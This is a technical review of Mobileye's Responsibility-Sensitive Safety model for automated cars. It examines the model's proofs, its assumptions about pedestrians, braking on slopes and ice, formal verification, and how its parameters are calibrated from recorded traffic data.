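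Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a second assumption for fast roads, where the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary one. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. The follower may assume that the driver ahead is obeying RSS and would therefore have braked for an obstacle. If that driver swerves instead and the follower hits the stationary car, possibly nobody is responsible, because the follower made a permitted assumption and the driver who broke the rules wasn't in the collision.

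### Blaming the child

Comparing average speeds can produce the odd result that a car is responsible for a gentler collision but not for a harder one. Suppose a car passes two metres from a row of parked cars at 3 m/s, a little over the limit in the table, and a child runs out at 3.5 m/s. She reaches the car after 0.57 seconds. The car has covered 1.7 metres in that time, less than her two, so it isn't responsible, though it hits her at 2.7 m/s. If she comes out at 2 m/s instead, she reaches the car after one second. The car has then covered 2.5 metres, so it is responsible, although it did the same thing as before and hits her at only 1 m/s.

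Mobileye considers it common sense to blame a pedestrian who was moving much faster than the car. That may be true of an adult who sprints into the road without looking, but it is harder to accept for a five-year-old, because people expect small children to run after balls and drivers to allow for it. The law often reflects this. In Germany, for example, a child under ten is generally not liable for damage from an accident with a motor vehicle.

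If a car passes a child at 9 km/h, brakes at once and still touches the child, most people would probably agree that the driver did nothing wrong. They needn't conclude that the child did. On a street where small children play, a driver can be wholly responsible for preventing a collision without being to blame for one that happens anyway. A rule for automated cars only has to settle how slowly the car must go. The weaker rule gives a sensible answer to that, even though it is a poor basis for judging the child.

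The assumption in the last version fits ordinary judgement much less well. Few people would excuse a driver for passing parked cars outside a primary school at 50 km/h on the assumption that no child would step out. RSS's own rule about limited visibility calls for care in such places, and the original paper's example is a child behind a parked car. Mobileye's *AVs and the Drive for Pedestrian Safety* also mentions giving parked vehicles more room and slowing down where visibility is poor, and adds that regulators can check and approve the worst case used in the calculations.

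### Later rules for people on foot and on bicycles

Most earlier research on RSS dealt with cars on marked roads. In *Vulnerable Road Users in Structured Environments with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Pasch, Oboril and colleagues (2021) examined how the RSS calculation for open areas, where a pedestrian can head in any direction, works on ordinary streets, and which values its parameters might take. Intel's open-source RSS library has separate rules for normal roads, junctions and open areas, and a separate class for pedestrians. An interface in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lets researchers test the library with simulated pedestrians. The simulator gives the library true data about the scene, so these tests leave out the difficulty of seeing people.

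Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, calibrated RSS for conflicts between cars and pedestrians and found it safer and smoother than both automatic emergency braking and human drivers. The result is encouraging for pedestrians the car can see, but it applies only to RSS with the calibrated values.

A 2022 IEEE standard lists what an automated car must assume about other road users. For a pedestrian walking beside the road, the assumptions include limits on how fast they may move or accelerate towards the car and how far they may stray from a straight line. For a pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk, the standard adds limits on motion along the road and on turning. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) looks for suitable values in almost three hours of drone footage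 from a university campus in Aachen, and takes the most extreme behaviour recorded as the limit.

In 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car's path, nobody moved towards the car at more than 0.22 m/s. The category contains only people whose paths were not expected to cross the car's. A child who ran into the road would have been in another category, so an engineer can't use the figure as a limit for people who may step out. In 132 cases of a cyclist riding ahead of a car, the cyclists braked at up to 2.5 m/s², about a fifth harder than the vehicles in the same position. A cyclist braking in an emergency would probably exceed this value.

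Gassmann, Dey and colleagues at Intel Labs accept in *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (2022) that RSS doesn't remove all the risk from hidden people. They propose a separate safety layer that keeps estimating the risk while the car drives, with RSS checking the planned movements. They returned to the problem in *Application of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in areas with limited visibility* (2024).

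Several newer methods return to the worst-case assumptions that RSS gave up, and limit the extra caution this requires by calculating where a hidden person or vehicle could be. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a shield that works with any planner and overrides it before a hidden obstacle appears. Its proof covers every obstacle movement included in the method's prediction, so, as with the passive margin, the guarantee does not hold if somebody moves faster than predicted. In the physical test, a small wheeled robot approached a corner with another robot hidden behind a wall. With a shield that ignored hidden obstacles, it reacted too late and collided. With the new shield, it steered away from the corner before it could see the other robot, and reached its goal. The test shows that the method runs on real hardware, but a single staged crossing can't show how often it would slow a robot when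 nobody is there.

A shield of this kind can also make driving unpleasant. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three planners in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill, with or without a stationary vehicle behind it. The planner that ignored hidden vehicles couldn't stop in time. The same planner with a shield stopped just in time, but when the road was clear, it accelerated hard until the shield intervened again. The third slowed down early enough that the shield never had to intervene, and it could still stop if there was a vehicle. Because the hidden vehicle was stationary, the problem was easier than one involving a running child.

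For hidden pedestrians, *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a hand-written driver as the example for a learned one. The hand-written driver slows down before every spot that could conceal somebody, whether or not a pedestrian is about to appear. If one does, it aims to stop a metre short, waits until the way is clear and then drives on. The 200 simulated pedestrians, a fifth of them children, move at 1.27 to 2.80 m/s. The top speed is almost the same as that of Mobileye's child with the ball, and well below the 3.5 m/s that a five-year-old can reach.

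## What the proofs for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety establish

By definition, a car that obeys RSS is never responsible for a crash, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the responsible party as whoever did not make the proper response. The theorem that needs a proof is that two road users who can see each other and both make their proper responses will not collide. If this were false, two cars could obey every rule and still crash, and neither would be responsible under RSS.

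### The induction

The simplest version of the proof covers two cars that share a lane and never reverse. It divides the rear car's journey into stretches and shows that each stretch begins at a safe distance and contains no collision.

RSS lets the rear car set off only at a safe distance, so the first stretch begins at one. As long as the distance stays safe, the cars can't touch. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car makes its proper response. The distance was safe a moment earlier, and a safe distance is defined as one from which this response prevents a collision however the front car brakes within its limit. The stretch ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car has to wait for a safe distance before it moves off, and the front car can't hit it in the meantime because the front car doesn't reverse. So the next stretch also begins at a safe distance,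 and the argument repeats for as long as the cars drive.

The invariant is that either the distance is safe, or the car is carrying out a response that began when the distance stopped being safe. The invariant includes the second case because the distance may be unsafe for a while.

With several lanes, the same argument applies to whichever distance became unsafe last, because the proper response protects that one. In the example of the van that drifts towards the car, the sideways response alone prevents a collision, whatever happens lengthwise.

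### What the car has to deliver

The proof by induction relies on four conditions that can't be established mathematically: the car reacts in time, its own motion stays within bounds, its perception is correct, and a proper response is always available.

When a car follows another at 20 m/s with the required gap of 43 metres, its half-second response time must cover everything between the front car's braking and its own, including the time its software needs to notice the braking. If the rear car takes a full second to start braking and accelerates until then, it hits the front car at about 45 km/h.

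Software can cap the car's own acceleration. It must also cap the car's braking, because the driver behind relies on that limit, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues forbid a car to exceed it. The limit lengthens the stopping distance even if there is nobody behind and a child in front. From 20 m/s, a car that could brake at 10 m/s² would stop in 20 metres, but a car limited to 8 m/s² needs 25.

The proof also assumes that every position and speed is exact. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is 18, the front car stops almost five metres short of where it was expected to, and the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. Mobileye addresses perception errors with a statistical argument, which it says needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. The argument requires at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each missed an object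 once in 30,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. That holds only if their failures are independent, and heavy rain could impair both at once.

The last requirement fails whenever the road doesn't provide the assumed braking, and it can also fail because of what another road user does. The theorem covers only responses that start from a safe state, so if the van ignores its duty and ends up 15 metres ahead in the car's lane, the proof no longer applies. The car still has a duty to take evasive action, but nobody has proved that an evasive manoeuvre exists.

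### Duties towards several cars

The theorem about pairs of cars extends to traffic only if a car can carry out its responses to all its neighbours at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it always can, because every response limits the car's lengthwise or sideways motion along its own route. In their example, a car has one neighbour ahead and another alongside, and it can brake lengthwise for the first and sideways for the second at the same time. A car with neighbours on both sides only has to stop moving sideways to respond correctly to both.

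This is logically correct, but tyres use the same supply of grip for braking and steering. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that on a bend, the force that keeps the car on its curve is not available for stopping it.

A car driving at 20 m/s round a bend with a radius of 200 metres needs 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration to follow its lane. If it also has to brake at 1 m/s² sideways in the same direction and at 4 m/s² lengthwise, the tyres must supply 3 m/s² sideways and 4 m/s² lengthwise, or 5 m/s² combined. A wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 allows only 4.9 m/s², so the car can't quite meet both braking requirements, even though they don't contradict each other. For the theorem to hold, an engineer would have to choose braking values that the car can achieve in combination, in a bend, on that road.

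### If everybody complies

If no two road users who comply with RSS can collide, a road where everybody complies has no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". This result follows directly when all road users can see each other, but cases with hidden road users need a further proof because RSS lets drivers make assumptions about what they can't see.

That proof is an induction on distance. Two road users 10 centimetres apart can certainly see each other. If all pairs closer than some distance behave as if they could see each other, then so does a pair at exactly that distance with a third vehicle blocking the view. The third vehicle is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so it responds properly to both. The rear driver can therefore rely on it, for example by correctly assuming that the car ahead would have braked for an obstacle.

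As written, the proof considers only views blocked by other road users. Because a building can't make a proper response, the argument at a blind corner has to rest on the speeds that drivers may assume for hidden traffic and on everyone keeping to those speeds. The paper requires this of drivers, but the proof doesn't work through the case.

Utopia assumes that everyone follows the rules, so it gives no crash rate for traffic in which some people break them. One driver who breaks them can be enough to make two others collide, for example by swerving and revealing a stationary car.

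A car that is never responsible for a collision under RSS can still be in many of them. Suppose an automated car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, as the rules allow. A human driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed, who reacts after one second and brakes just as hard, will hit it at a closing speed of 8 m/s, and the automated car is not responsible. If its software often brakes like this for reasons people can't see, it will be hit often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that simulators may fail to show that a new driving policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, and the theorem wouldn't show this either.

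### One rule for each scenario

Hasuo reworked RSS so that logicians could see which parts are theorems. In his version, each rule pairs a checkable condition with a response and applies to one driving scenario, such as following another car in a single lane. The proofs assume that other people follow the five common-sense rules of RSS, which he calls responsibility principles. The car must follow these principles too, so that others can assume the same of it.

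For the rule about following, Hasuo proves that the response avoids a collision, but he argues only informally that it respects the principles, because a principle like "don't cut in recklessly" has no exact definition. He also proves that a whole journey is free of collisions if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a response that began when its condition held. Applying this result to real driving requires rules for every scenario a car might meet. Hasuo admits that writing them might seem endless, but he points out that a proved rule does not need to be proved again.

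Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, divide the safety claim into a lemma, that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules, and an assumption, that they do comply. Only the lemma needs a proof, and it can be proved without modelling the inside of a car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each vehicle as a black box under contract. Haydon and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because a shield can enforce the rules on automated cars, while law and custom enforce mild ones on everybody else, such as not jumping onto a motorway. But the proof does not cover the hardest questions, which are about sensors, tyres and human drivers.

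### Finishing a manoeuvre

The basic response usually ends with the car stopped in its lane, which is a poor place to stop when an automated car has to give up driving on a motorway. Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, in which a rule guarantees both that the car reaches a goal and that it stays safe on the way. Their main example is pulling over.

The proofs use statements of the form

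$$\{A\}\ \alpha\ \{B\} : S$$

which means that if $A$ holds when the manoeuvre $\alpha$ starts, the manoeuvre comes to an end, $B$ holds at that point, and $S$ holds throughout. $S$ is the absence of a collision and $B$ is the goal, for instance that the car is standing on the hard shoulder. The box formulas of the robot proofs are also true of a program that never finishes, but these statements are not.

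An engineer can join two such statements if the first ends in the state that the second needs, and can therefore split a long manoeuvre into pieces and work backwards. Suppose there are 50 free metres on the shoulder and the car brakes at 4 m/s². In the final piece, the car can then stop from any speed up to 20 m/s. The piece before it, steering onto the shoulder, must end with the car at 20 m/s or less and all 50 metres still ahead. That requirement determines when and how fast the car may start to steer, and whether it has to slow down first. The car checks the condition for the first piece before it begins the manoeuvre.

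### Proofs by computer

In 2022, Hasuo wrote that the existing proofs for RSS were mathematical but had not been checked by computer, and he warned of human error in complicated scenarios. An earlier version of Mobileye's own paper contains an example. At a junction, the car in front has priority over the one behind it, but that version defines the car in front as the one further from the crossing. Read literally, this would make the nearer car brake for the more distant one. The last version corrects the definition. For junctions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say only that it is easy to verify that their induction still holds.

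*Slow Down, Move Over* supplied a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise rule a year after Hasuo's warning. The study also turned the model into Python code by steps that preserve safety, so the proof carries over to the code. The code ran in a simulator, where monitors measured how closely the simulated cars matched the model. Researchers can also use such code to test a model they haven't yet proved, because a collision in the simulator is a counterexample to the model. The proof covers only lengthwise motion, so it excludes sideways maneuvers such as cutting in.

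Haydon and colleagues studied a car turning right at a junction across the path of an oncoming car, with traffic keeping to the left, as in Japan. This scenario has many cases, because each driver may be waiting, braking or crossing while the other does something else, and people who list the cases by hand tend to miss some. In this method, an engineer draws a separate diagram for each vehicle, showing its driving modes and the conditions for switching between them, and chooses the response. Software combines the diagrams and derives the condition under which that response is safe.

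Haydon and colleagues report that the resulting rule was safe and not overly cautious in their experiments. They describe the method as the first formal framework for proving control strategies safe at intersections. The guarantee covers only this turn with this response. A different junction needs a new derivation, though the software automates most of it.

They also warn against using a rule outside its scenario. They cite a report that the autopilot of the CARLA simulator behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS library was safeguarding it. They attribute this to the library applying what was essentially the rule for following another car.

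### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast studied RSS as part of a project to validate and improve it. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported the research and employed Weast. The three confirmed RSS's formula for following distance in ordinary cases and found the flaw that appears when the rear car brakes harder than the front one. Their corrected version also calculates how much the distance between the cars shrinks while both are still moving, and uses the larger of that figure and the original distance.

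Their main objection is that a car doesn't know how hard it can brake. The grip of a tyre is the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the force that presses the car onto the road. A slope reduces that force slightly, and on the way down gravity also pulls the car forwards. On a slope of angle $\theta$, the strongest braking is therefore

$$b = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.45, a car can brake at 4.4 m/s² on a flat road but at only 3.4 m/s² down a 10% slope. With a coefficient of 0.1, which is typical of ice, the brakes can only cancel gravity on that slope, so the car never stops.

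A slope or slippery surface is less of a problem when it affects both cars equally, because the front car can't stop quickly either. The danger arises when the front car can brake harder than the rear car. In a dip with 10% slopes and a friction coefficient of 0.45, a front car that is already climbing can brake at 5.4 m/s², while a rear car that is still descending can brake at only 3.4 m/s². Koopman and colleagues give the example of snowy weather in which the front car brakes on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

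Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and are assumed to be able to brake at half of $g$, or 4.9 m/s². With a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3 $g$ during that time, RSS requires a gap of 20.6 metres. But the rear car is on ice and brakes at only 0.1 $g$. It covers 13 metres before it responds and needs another 357 to stop, while the front car stops in 64, so the safe distance would have been 306 metres. With a gap of 20.6 metres, the rear car hits the front one less than three seconds after the front car starts to brake, at a closing speed of about 13 m/s.

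An engineer could assume the worst road everywhere, but the distances become absurd. These are the figures of Koopman and colleagues for the same speeds and response time, with a front car that may brake at up to 1 $g$:

| Braking the rear car can count on | Required distance at 25 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 $g$ | 40.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.5 $g$ | 52.4 m | 2.1 s |
| 0.4 $g$ | 70.3 m | 2.8 s |
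| 0.3 $g$ | 100.1 m | 4.0 s |
| 0.1 $g$ | 338.2 m | 13.5 s |
| 0.05 $g$ | 695.3 m | 27.8 s |

The front car can decelerate at more than 1 $g$. Some tyres have a friction coefficient above one, some owners fit better brakes, and a falling boulder can stop a car faster than any brakes. The rear car may brake less hard than expected because its brakes are worn, overheated or wet from a puddle.

Koopman and colleagues divide driving conditions more finely than Mobileye, which has separate values for wet roads, ice and snow. They define many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains, and prove a safe distance for the worst case within each. One region might be flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a hill with patches of ice. The car estimates which region it is in and keeps the corresponding distance.

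The estimate can be wrong, so uncertainty remains, but only about whether the car has chosen the right region. Koopman and colleagues prefer this to putting probabilities into the distance formula, which they think would give up much of the value of a proof. The car can use circumstantial evidence to choose. For example, it can expect ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather before any sensor detects it, or slow right down when a ball rolls into the street in case a child follows. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to later work.

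Engineers can test some of this on real roads by driving a car through the worst case of each region, and the car can try its brakes now and then to check that they still work as assumed. Ice that begins halfway through an emergency stop is harder, because the car must already be in the cautious region by then.

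## Assumed driver behaviour compared with recorded traffic

The RSS proofs work for any braking rates, accelerations and response times, so engineers can't use them to choose the values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS library, describes its values as suggestions that can change at any time. Engineers look for better values in naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic made without instructing the drivers. Drones and roadside cameras film everybody on a short stretch of road, while sensors in a car record that car and the traffic around it over long trips.

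### How hard people brake

In the drone footage from the Aachen campus, Certad and colleagues found 328 cases of a car driving behind another vehicle. The hardest braking by any vehicle in front was 2.0 m/s², a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the RSS example. In *AV Safety Metrics*, a presentation for Intel, Elli (2021) examined three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. Braking reached 4 m/s² in only 0.15% of the car-following cases.

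These drivers could have braked much harder. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, put the braking limit on a good dry road at 8 m/s², based on tyre-road friction. The Aachen footage shows only the braking people needed, and in three hours on a campus apparently nobody needed an emergency stop. Using 2.0 m/s² as the limit in the RSS formula would give a following distance of zero at 50 km/h, because the car in front would seem to need 48 metres to stop and the car behind at most 37. With 8 m/s² the distance is 25 metres.

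Larger datasets can have the opposite problem. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) measured the share of road users in four datasets who sped up or braked at more than 6 m/s². It was almost 10% in Lyft's 1,118 hours of data, nearly 12% in Argoverse 2 and about 1% in nuPlan, all recorded by sensors on cars. In DeepUrban, 66 hours of drone footage, it was 0.00%.

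No city has traffic in which one road user in ten brakes that hard. The Lyft data also contain speeds of nearly 100 m/s (360 km/h), and Kurenkov and colleagues attribute such extremes to noise. They calculate acceleration from positions recorded ten times a second, so an error of three centimetres in a single frame produces a false acceleration of 6 m/s². They recommend filtering some datasets thoroughly before training driving systems on them. Noise also makes it hard to derive a braking limit from such data, because the few genuine emergency stops look much like measurement errors.

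### Response times, sideways motion and speed

Response times are hard to extract from drone footage, which shows when a driver brakes but not when he noticed a reason to. Certad and colleagues left them out. Althoff and Lösch collected earlier studies, in which most people took about one second to react. Drivers took an average of 2.2 seconds to reach full braking in a simulator and 2.3 on a test track, because many brake too gently at first. For automated cars, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, cite an average of about 0.83 seconds from road tests in California.

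| Quantity | Value in the RSS example | Measured value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of the vehicle in front | up to 8 m/s² | at most 2.0 m/s² in 328 cases | Certad and colleagues |
| Acceleration of the vehicle behind | up to 3 m/s² | at most 2.7 m/s² in 352 cases | Certad and colleagues |
| Sideways acceleration of a vehicle in another lane | up to 0.5 m/s² | at most 1.2 m/s² in 2,832 cases | Certad and colleagues |
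| Response time of a human driver | 0.5 s | about 1 s | Althoff and Lösch |
| Response time of an automated car | 0.5 s | 0.83 s on average | Lin and colleagues |

An automated car with a response time of 0.83 seconds needs to stay 56 metres behind another car at 20 m/s, instead of 43. The proof requires an even longer distance, because 0.83 seconds is an average and the proof must use the longest response time.

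Human response time matters most for sideways distances. In the example of the drifting van, the van's driver had half a second to respond under RSS, so the sideways distance became unsafe at 1.64 metres. If he needs a full second, the distance becomes unsafe at 2.67 metres. The van and the car were only two metres apart while holding their lanes, so the situation would be dangerous as soon as the van began to drift at that speed.

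Sideways acceleration makes a smaller difference. With the 1.2 m/s² from Aachen, two vehicles holding their lanes need about 0.85 metres between them instead of 0.39. Cars have enough room for this, but two lorries side by side in 3.5-metre lanes have less than a metre between them.

Assumptions about speed matter where drivers can't see each other. Kurenkov and colleagues found that the share of road users moving faster than 14 m/s (about 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns) ranged from about 1% in the nuPlan dataset to 6% in Argoverse 2. Some of these drivers may have been on faster roads and some of the speeds are noise, so the figures don't show how many people were speeding.

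### How closely people follow

Althoff and Lösch wanted to know whether an automated car could keep a safe distance without disrupting traffic. They used camera recordings of 6,101 vehicles on a Los Angeles freeway, US 101, during a morning rush hour, and of 2,442 vehicles on a nearby boulevard. Their safe distance is the one that the RSS formula gives if both cars brake equally hard and the rear car doesn't accelerate while it responds:

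$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{v_r^2 - v_f^2}{2b}$$

The calculation used a braking rate $b$ of 8 m/s² and a response time of two seconds for human drivers. By that standard, drivers were too close to the car in front in 61% of the recorded moments on the freeway and 52% on the boulevard. The count leaves out cars more than five times the safe distance away, so the share among all traffic would be somewhat lower. With the values in the RSS example, the required gap is 1.6 seconds at 10 m/s and 2.2 seconds at 20 m/s, so many of these drivers would still be too close.

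Althoff and Lösch then imagined replacing each driver with an automated car that kept the same distance but responded in 0.3 seconds. Only 1% of the moments on the freeway and 3% on the boulevard were still unsafe. Response times of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds gave similar results. They concluded that automated cars could drive safely while fitting in with traffic.

The conclusion depends on both cars braking equally hard. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, their formula then requires a gap of only 6 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8, the gap rises to 14 metres, and if the rear car can manage only 4 m/s², to 31. The main objection that Koopman and his co-authors raised against RSS was that brakes and grip differ.

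People can follow too closely for years without a crash because the car in front hardly ever makes a full emergency stop. Short gaps still cause crashes, however. UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurers, says it began its study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* because accidents due to insufficient distance had become more frequent.

Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, doubt that one threshold can separate risky from normal following. They used data from 39 Belgian drivers, covering 7,163 trips and about 2,450 hours. Earlier research they cite found that crash risk stays low while the time gap is longer than the driver's reaction time, and that people's gaps vary with speed, visibility and road type. Their software therefore adjusts its thresholds as conditions change. The RSS distance already changes with speed, but an engineer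 would have to supply different values for fog or a city street.

### Fitting the formula to drivers

Instead of measuring each quantity separately, researchers can choose the values that make the formula match the distances people keep. Elli's method looks for the response time $\rho$, acceleration $a$ and braking rates $b_r$ and $b_f$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_t \left| d_i(t) - d_i^{RSS}(t) \right|,$$

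where $d_i(t)$ is the distance that driver $i$ kept at time $t$ and $d_i^{RSS}(t)$ is the RSS distance at the same moment. One version fits the ordinary cases, under the constraint that the resulting distance must be at least as long as the distances in the cases with hard braking. Another fits the hard-braking cases and must not exceed the distances in the ordinary ones. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), which describes the same approach, stresses that it needs few critical events or crashes, which are rare in any recording.

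The fit to ordinary cases gave a response time of 1.92 seconds. Elli then replaced it with 0.5 seconds, the assumed value for an automated car, which shortens the required distance at 20 m/s by at least 28 metres. This makes sense only if 1.92 seconds is really a response time. That is plausible, because it is close to the time people take to reach full braking, but four unknown values determine a single distance, so very different combinations fit equally well. For example, at 20 m/s, a response time of just under 1.1 seconds with braking at 6 m/s² requires the same 43 metres as 0.5 seconds with braking at 4 m/s².

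A fit of this kind also tends to reflect typical driving, so many drivers keep less distance than the formula requires. It can give a regulator a useful measure of unusually close driving, but not the worst case that a proof needs.

Several calibrations use data from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded drivers in ordinary traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) replayed 200 events from it in a simulator, each one a case where another vehicle cut in and the two came within three seconds of colliding. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, also used naturalistic data to calibrate RSS for one car following another.

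The same group, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, considered RSS too conservative and then tried to shorten the required distance in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2022). Instead of the greatest possible acceleration during the response time, their formula uses the car's acceleration a moment earlier, or zero if it was braking. They also added a small gap for cars at a standstill. For a car at a steady 20 m/s, the first change reduces the required distance from 43 to 35 metres.

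Both formulas were tested inside two car-following controllers on 6,146 cases from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. With the new formula, the simulated cars drove faster, closer together and with more comfortable acceleration. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near-crashes. In most near-crashes, the new formula raised the average shortest time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds in the other. These are large improvements, but the human driver has usually reacted badly in a near-crash, so any attentive controller should do better. Part of the proof also no longer holds with the new formula, because a car at a steady speed may start to accelerate just before the car in front brakes, and the shorter distance doesn't allow for that.

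Lin and colleagues describe two analyses of German motorway traffic based on highD, a set of 16 hours of drone recordings. Naumann and others proposed values that allow a thorough safety check without holding up traffic. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) extended the work from following to overtaking.

*SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts where road users will go, estimates limits on acceleration, braking and sideways motion for each scene from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles. That suits a forecast, which only has to be right most of the time. It would be risky in a safety envelope, because a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still make an emergency stop.

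### A maximum or a percentile

A worst-case proof seems to require assuming the most extreme behaviour on record. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that the vehicle with the strongest brakes, such as a race car, would then determine the distance to keep behind every vehicle. In the RSS example, that distance could grow from 43 metres towards the 68 metres required behind a car that stops instantly.

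The effect is much greater for people on foot. Certad and colleagues found a maximum acceleration of 6.45 m/s² among 1,464 pedestrians crossing the road in Aachen, which may be a tracking error or one person breaking into a run. In the example of the woman standing on a residential street, the RSS calculation used an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the car had to stay 50 centimetres away. If she accelerated at 6.45 m/s² while responding, the distance would be 3.4 metres. A car that couldn't keep that far away would have to slow down until it could stop before reaching her, and do the same for everybody standing near the road.

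Blind junctions would become just as difficult if the assumed speed limit were set at the observed maximum. The fastest vehicle in the DeepUrban data travelled at 28 m/s, which Kurenkov and colleagues consider plausible. A driver joining a main road from behind a building would have to allow for a hidden car at that speed, which needs up to 123 metres to stop. If the driver may assume that nobody exceeds 14 m/s, that distance falls to 37 metres. A longer recording would contain a faster vehicle, so this limit would keep rising as researchers collected more data.

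An engineer can instead choose a percentile, for example the braking rate that 99.9% of drivers stay below. The theorem remains true, but it now leaves out a known share of encounters. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities that somebody exceeds each of $k$ limits in an encounter, and the automated car does everything the proof requires of it, then

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{somebody exceeds a limit}) \le p_1 + \dots + p_k.$$

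With four limits at the 99.9th percentile, the proof allows for a collision in up to 0.4% of encounters. That would be a very poor safety record, but the real rate should be far lower, because exceeding one limit rarely causes a crash by itself. For example, when the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car needs a gap of 48 metres if it accelerates as hard as it can before responding, but only 40 if it holds its speed. The actual gap is 43 metres, so in the second case it stops in time.

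This slack helps less when several limits fail together. They often will, because a driver who brakes unusually hard may be reacting to the same ice or obstacle that affects the car behind.

The choice of encounters also affects the percentile. In Elli's data, a braking limit of 4 m/s² would cover more than 99.8% of the car-following cases. Assuming the front car brakes no harder than that, the RSS example requires a gap of only 18 metres at 20 m/s. If the front car then makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², a rear car that accelerates before responding and then brakes at 4 m/s² hits it at a closing speed of about 13 m/s. The gap is long enough in nearly all traffic but too short for the emergency stops it is meant to cover. A percentile of emergency stops would be a better basis, but recordings contain few of them.

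Very rare behaviour also brings back the mileage problem that Mobileye wanted to solve with a proof. The company's target was one fatal accident in a billion hours, while the longest of the eleven datasets that Kurenkov and colleagues list covers 1,667 hours. To estimate what drivers do once in a million hours, researchers have to extrapolate from such recordings, and the result depends on the statistical distribution they assume. Still, recordings of other drivers have an advantage over test drives because they remain useful when a manufacturer changes its software, though they may become outdated if people learn to drive differently around automated cars.

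### Automated cars among human drivers

*Vision Zero* (2019), another paper about RSS, argues that RSS could eliminate accidents without reducing the amount of traffic that roads can carry. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the chosen values. If every car in a lane is five metres long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the RSS distance, the lane carries the following traffic:

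| Braking of the rear car | Response time | Distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 43 m | 1,490 |
| 6 m/s² | 0.83 s | 35 m | 1,810 |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 24 m | 2,490 |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 14 m | 3,730 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour today, so RSS could either reduce or increase its capacity. To reach the higher figures, a car must brake hard whenever the car in front does, which is dangerous if a person is driving close behind.

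Qi (2024) concludes in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone can't guarantee safety when automated cars share the road with human drivers. In his solution, as Lin and colleagues describe it, the automated car keeps an extra gap in front so that it can brake moderately and make up for the mistakes of the people around it.

In the earlier example, a human driver 15 metres behind an automated car hits it when it brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s. An automated car that relies on braking this hard may be only 14 metres behind the car in front. With a gap of 21 metres, it could brake at 6.5 m/s², and the human would stop just behind it. If every car left the extra seven metres, the capacity of the lane would fall from 3,730 to about 2,800 cars an hour.

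The recordings of Althoff and Lösch suggest that short gaps don't prevent other drivers from cutting in, although cut-ins are a common objection to longer gaps. In 29% of the lane changes on the freeway, the driver moved in front of a car that was already following too closely by the two-second standard. After the lane changes, 79% of the drivers behind were too close. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, 14% would have been too close on the freeway and 11% on the boulevard. They conclude that an automated car can hardly avoid unsafe cut-ins altogether.

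The automated cars were imaginary and kept the same distances as the human drivers they replaced, so the recordings can't show how many people would cut in front of a car that left 43 metres free in rush hour.

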